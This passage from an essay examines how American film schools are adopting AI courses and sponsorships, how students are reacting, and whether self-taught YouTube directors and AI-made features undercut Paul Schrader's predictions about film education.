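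The greatest danger to film schools is probably that AI will eliminate the first jobs their graduates hope to get. Suppose a degree costs $250,000 and half the graduates find work in film. Together the students have paid $500,000 for each job. If AI eliminates a quarter of those jobs, that figure rises to about $667,000, even if the teaching is as good as ever. Schrader could then be right that AI will upend film schools, but his remedy of hiring techies would not bring the jobs back.

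### Courses, credits and sponsors

American film schools are already responding to AI. The table lists some of what they did in 2025 and 2026, based on TheWrap's reporting, the schools' announcements and No Film School's *The AI Arms Race Hits Film School*.

| School | What it offers | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Loyola Marymount | AI producing and screenwriting course; Innovators Film Festival | Sony, Google and Adobe installations at the festival |
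| USC School of Dramatic Arts | Institute teaching actors to use AI | Adobe |
| NYU Tisch | AI video tools and training in some programmes | Runway |
| Chapman | $40,000 in grants for student films that use AI | Anonymous donors |
| CalArts | Centre for artists working with AI and machine learning | Chanel |
| New York Film Academy | Master's degree, one-year certificate and teenagers' workshops | None reported |

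Some of these are less radical than they sound. New York Film Academy promises to teach screenwriting, camera and lighting alongside AI. DePaul's film programme also has an AI policy. In a screenwriting course there, students worked with ChatGPT on character biographies and a scene-by-scene outline, then discussed in a workshop what had and hadn't helped. The instructor told Gizmodo that the course was otherwise much like his others.

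NYU has been careful about where it introduces AI. It began in 2025 with a virtual production master's course, according to NYU Tisch (2025). mxdwn Movies reports that a later deal gave free Runway credits to the university's technology-focused arts programmes but not to its main film school. Tisch's dean, Rubén Polendo, called the deal "an invitation to try another mode of working" in an interview relayed by The Culture Newspaper. But Richard Litvin, who chairs the undergraduate film programme's AI committee, told TheWrap that some colleagues see no good use for AI and that people worry about "speeding up the end of an industry that's already in trouble".

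The right-hand column of the table weakens the case for Schrader. If schools were adopting AI only because students demanded it, they wouldn't need so many sponsors. The Ankler's *USC to NYU* (2026) argues that Adobe, Google and Runway are paying to get future filmmakers used to their products while the unions try to restrict those products at work. USC School of Dramatic Arts says it aims to put creators "at the center of how these technologies evolve". Having a sponsor doesn't make that aim insincere, but sponsorship can make a subject look more popular than it is. Google's charitable arm also gave the Sundance Institute $2 million to train 100,000 artists in AI, but $20 per artist won't buy much training.

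The best evidence for Schrader is the popularity of Winters's course, which became the fastest-filling elective at Loyola Marymount's film school. More than half of the students began as sceptics, and Winters thinks most of them changed their minds. The effects company Secret Level offered one student a job on the strength of an AI short that the Innovators Film Festival had accepted. The festival is the university's own, and an AI avatar of the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave its first opening keynote, according to LMU Newsroom's *Loyola Marymount University’s Innovators Film Festival Offers AI-Focused Panels and Experiential Installations*. Selection was therefore a modest honour, though the job offer came from a company outside the university.

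A popular elective shows what students choose once they have enrolled, but Schrader was talking about whether they stay. Film schools don't seem to have published figures that would test this. TheWrap's *How Film Schools Are Bracing for Change* reports that enrolment is projected to fall, though famous schools such as NYU and USC are likely to be safe. If it does fall, AI will be hard to blame, because American births dropped after 2007 and so there will be fewer 18-year-olds to enrol anywhere. A useful comparison would follow similar schools with and without AI courses for several years and count how many students apply and how many leave.

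### Students who hate AI and take the course

Betsy Siegel used AI throughout her Chapman thesis film, including a script written by ChatGPT and a synthetic voice for the lead. Her professors encouraged her. She told Frank in *AI Wars Hit Film School* that about 30 classmates said nasty things to her face and two or three people told her to kill herself. Others told her that her parents must be disappointed after spending a quarter of a million dollars on her degree, though she had a full scholarship. She then went to law school.

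In April 2026 Chapman's film school used Instagram to advertise a symposium "visit" by Tilly Norwood, the world's most famous AI actress. The post drew more than a thousand comments and barely 300 likes. A student petition, *Dodge Off AI*, collected 497 signatures against it. Norwood appeared only in a music video, and one of her producers explained that her performance was a digital mask over van der Velden's movements. By Schrader's definition, she is therefore a hybrid, at least in that video. The Link's *No CTRL over AI* reports that Concordia University in Montreal also went ahead with an AI initiative in 2026 although students had criticised it.

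Angry students are more likely to comment than indifferent ones, so surveys are a better guide. *How Hollywood's youngest filmmakers are exposing Gen Z's real problem with AI* (Litman, 2026) cites Gallup polls in which only 22% of Generation Z were excited about AI, down 14 points in a year. They trusted it less than any other American age group, though they lead the world in using it. These polls are about AI in general. On AI in film there is mostly opinion writing, such as *Film industry is killing itself with AI* (Kwon, 2026), a student newspaper article that calls directors' growing enthusiasm for AI "one of the most concerning developments in 2026 for cinephiles".

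Jobs seem to be a large part of the worry. After graduates at the University of Central Florida booed a speaker for praising AI, a student told News 6 (2026) that young people accept that AI exists but struggle with the fact that "it's taking away job opportunities from us". In the station's Instagram poll, 88% chose "get it out of here", but people who felt strongly may have been more likely to vote. News 6 also cited a survey by the education company Cengage in which 30% of 2025 graduates had found full-time work, compared with 41% the year before. The survey doesn't show how much of that fall AI caused.

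Students who dislike AI may still fill an AI class because they fear employers will require it. Schrader's claim about retention could hold even if all the demand is this reluctant. But a school would be wrong to treat full classes as approval of AI and invite Tilly Norwood on that basis.

### Parsons and Barker

The two most successful young directors of 2026 started on YouTube. Kane Parsons taught himself visual effects on "a fairly crummy laptop" with Blender, a free program, and posted his first *Backrooms* short at 16. The feature cost $10 million and opened to $81.4 million in the United States and Canada, according to Westfield. Litman reports that Parsons, at 20, was the youngest director ever to open a film at number one there. The film had passed $350 million worldwide by July, according to mxdwn Movies' *A24’s Backrooms Surpasses $350 Million At The Global Box Office* (2026), and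 later reached $400 million.

Curry Barker, 26, made sketch comedy and then a 62-minute horror film, *Milk & Serial*, for $800. When he couldn't find a distributor, he put it on YouTube for free. His next feature, *Obsession*, cost about $750,000 and has grossed more than $520 million. A third YouTuber, Markiplier, paid for *Iron Lung* himself and got it into more than 3,000 cinemas without a studio. It earned over $40 million in its first month on a budget of around $4 million.

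These careers support Schrader's claim that there must be another way, since none of the three worked their way up through a studio. But they fit poorly with the rest of his argument, because another way already existed. It involved free software, cheap cameras and years of posting work for strangers to judge. Parsons, who would abolish generative AI if he could, didn't need it. The quarter of a million dollars that Siegel's critics mentioned is more than 300 times what *Milk & Serial* cost.

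Parsons is partly the sort of techie Schrader had in mind, because his technical skill got him noticed. But he learned it at home, so his success suggests that a young techie may not need film school, even one that hires techies to teach. He put off his college applications to make the film, according to a summary of Foreman's article.

Parsons and Barker skipped the entry-level jobs that usually begin a Hollywood career, but they still relied on much of the established industry. Will Soodik wrote the *Backrooms* screenplay, the producers included the experienced directors James Wan and Shawn Levy, and A24 released it. Blumhouse and Focus Features backed *Obsession*.

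Three hits also don't show how most aspiring filmmakers fare. Far more people post films on YouTube than get a deal with A24, and articles about the future of cinema don't cover the ones who fail. Film school is mainly useful to students who won't match Kane Parsons's success as a director, including those who want to edit, light or produce other people's films. The old route into the industry may be narrowing for them, but the number of junior jobs would be a better measure of that than the success of a few directors.

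### A feature made at home

Schrader is also said to have predicted that students will soon be making 90-minute photorealistic dramas at home. The prediction isn't in the fullest report of the keynote, and it is unclear when or where he made it. Two people made the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets* in two months, so what he predicted is very nearly possible already. Prof G Media's writer expected the film to have melting faces and six-fingered hands, but after seeing it he had to abandon the mocking article he had planned.

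Making a film with AI is still a lot of work. If the makers of *Dreams of Violets* worked full time, they spent about nine hours on each finished minute. Mendiboure spent 242 hours on *Catacombs*, or about 16 hours per finished minute if the short lasts 15 minutes. At those rates, one student working 40 hours a week would need between 21 and 36 weeks to make a 90-minute film, or most of an academic year. Better software will shorten this, but a student with high standards may spend the time saved on more attempts.

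Four students sharing the work equally could finish in five to nine weeks, about the length of a summer holiday. They would have to agree on a story and tell each other which shots were bad, and film school is still one of the easier places to find collaborators willing to do that.
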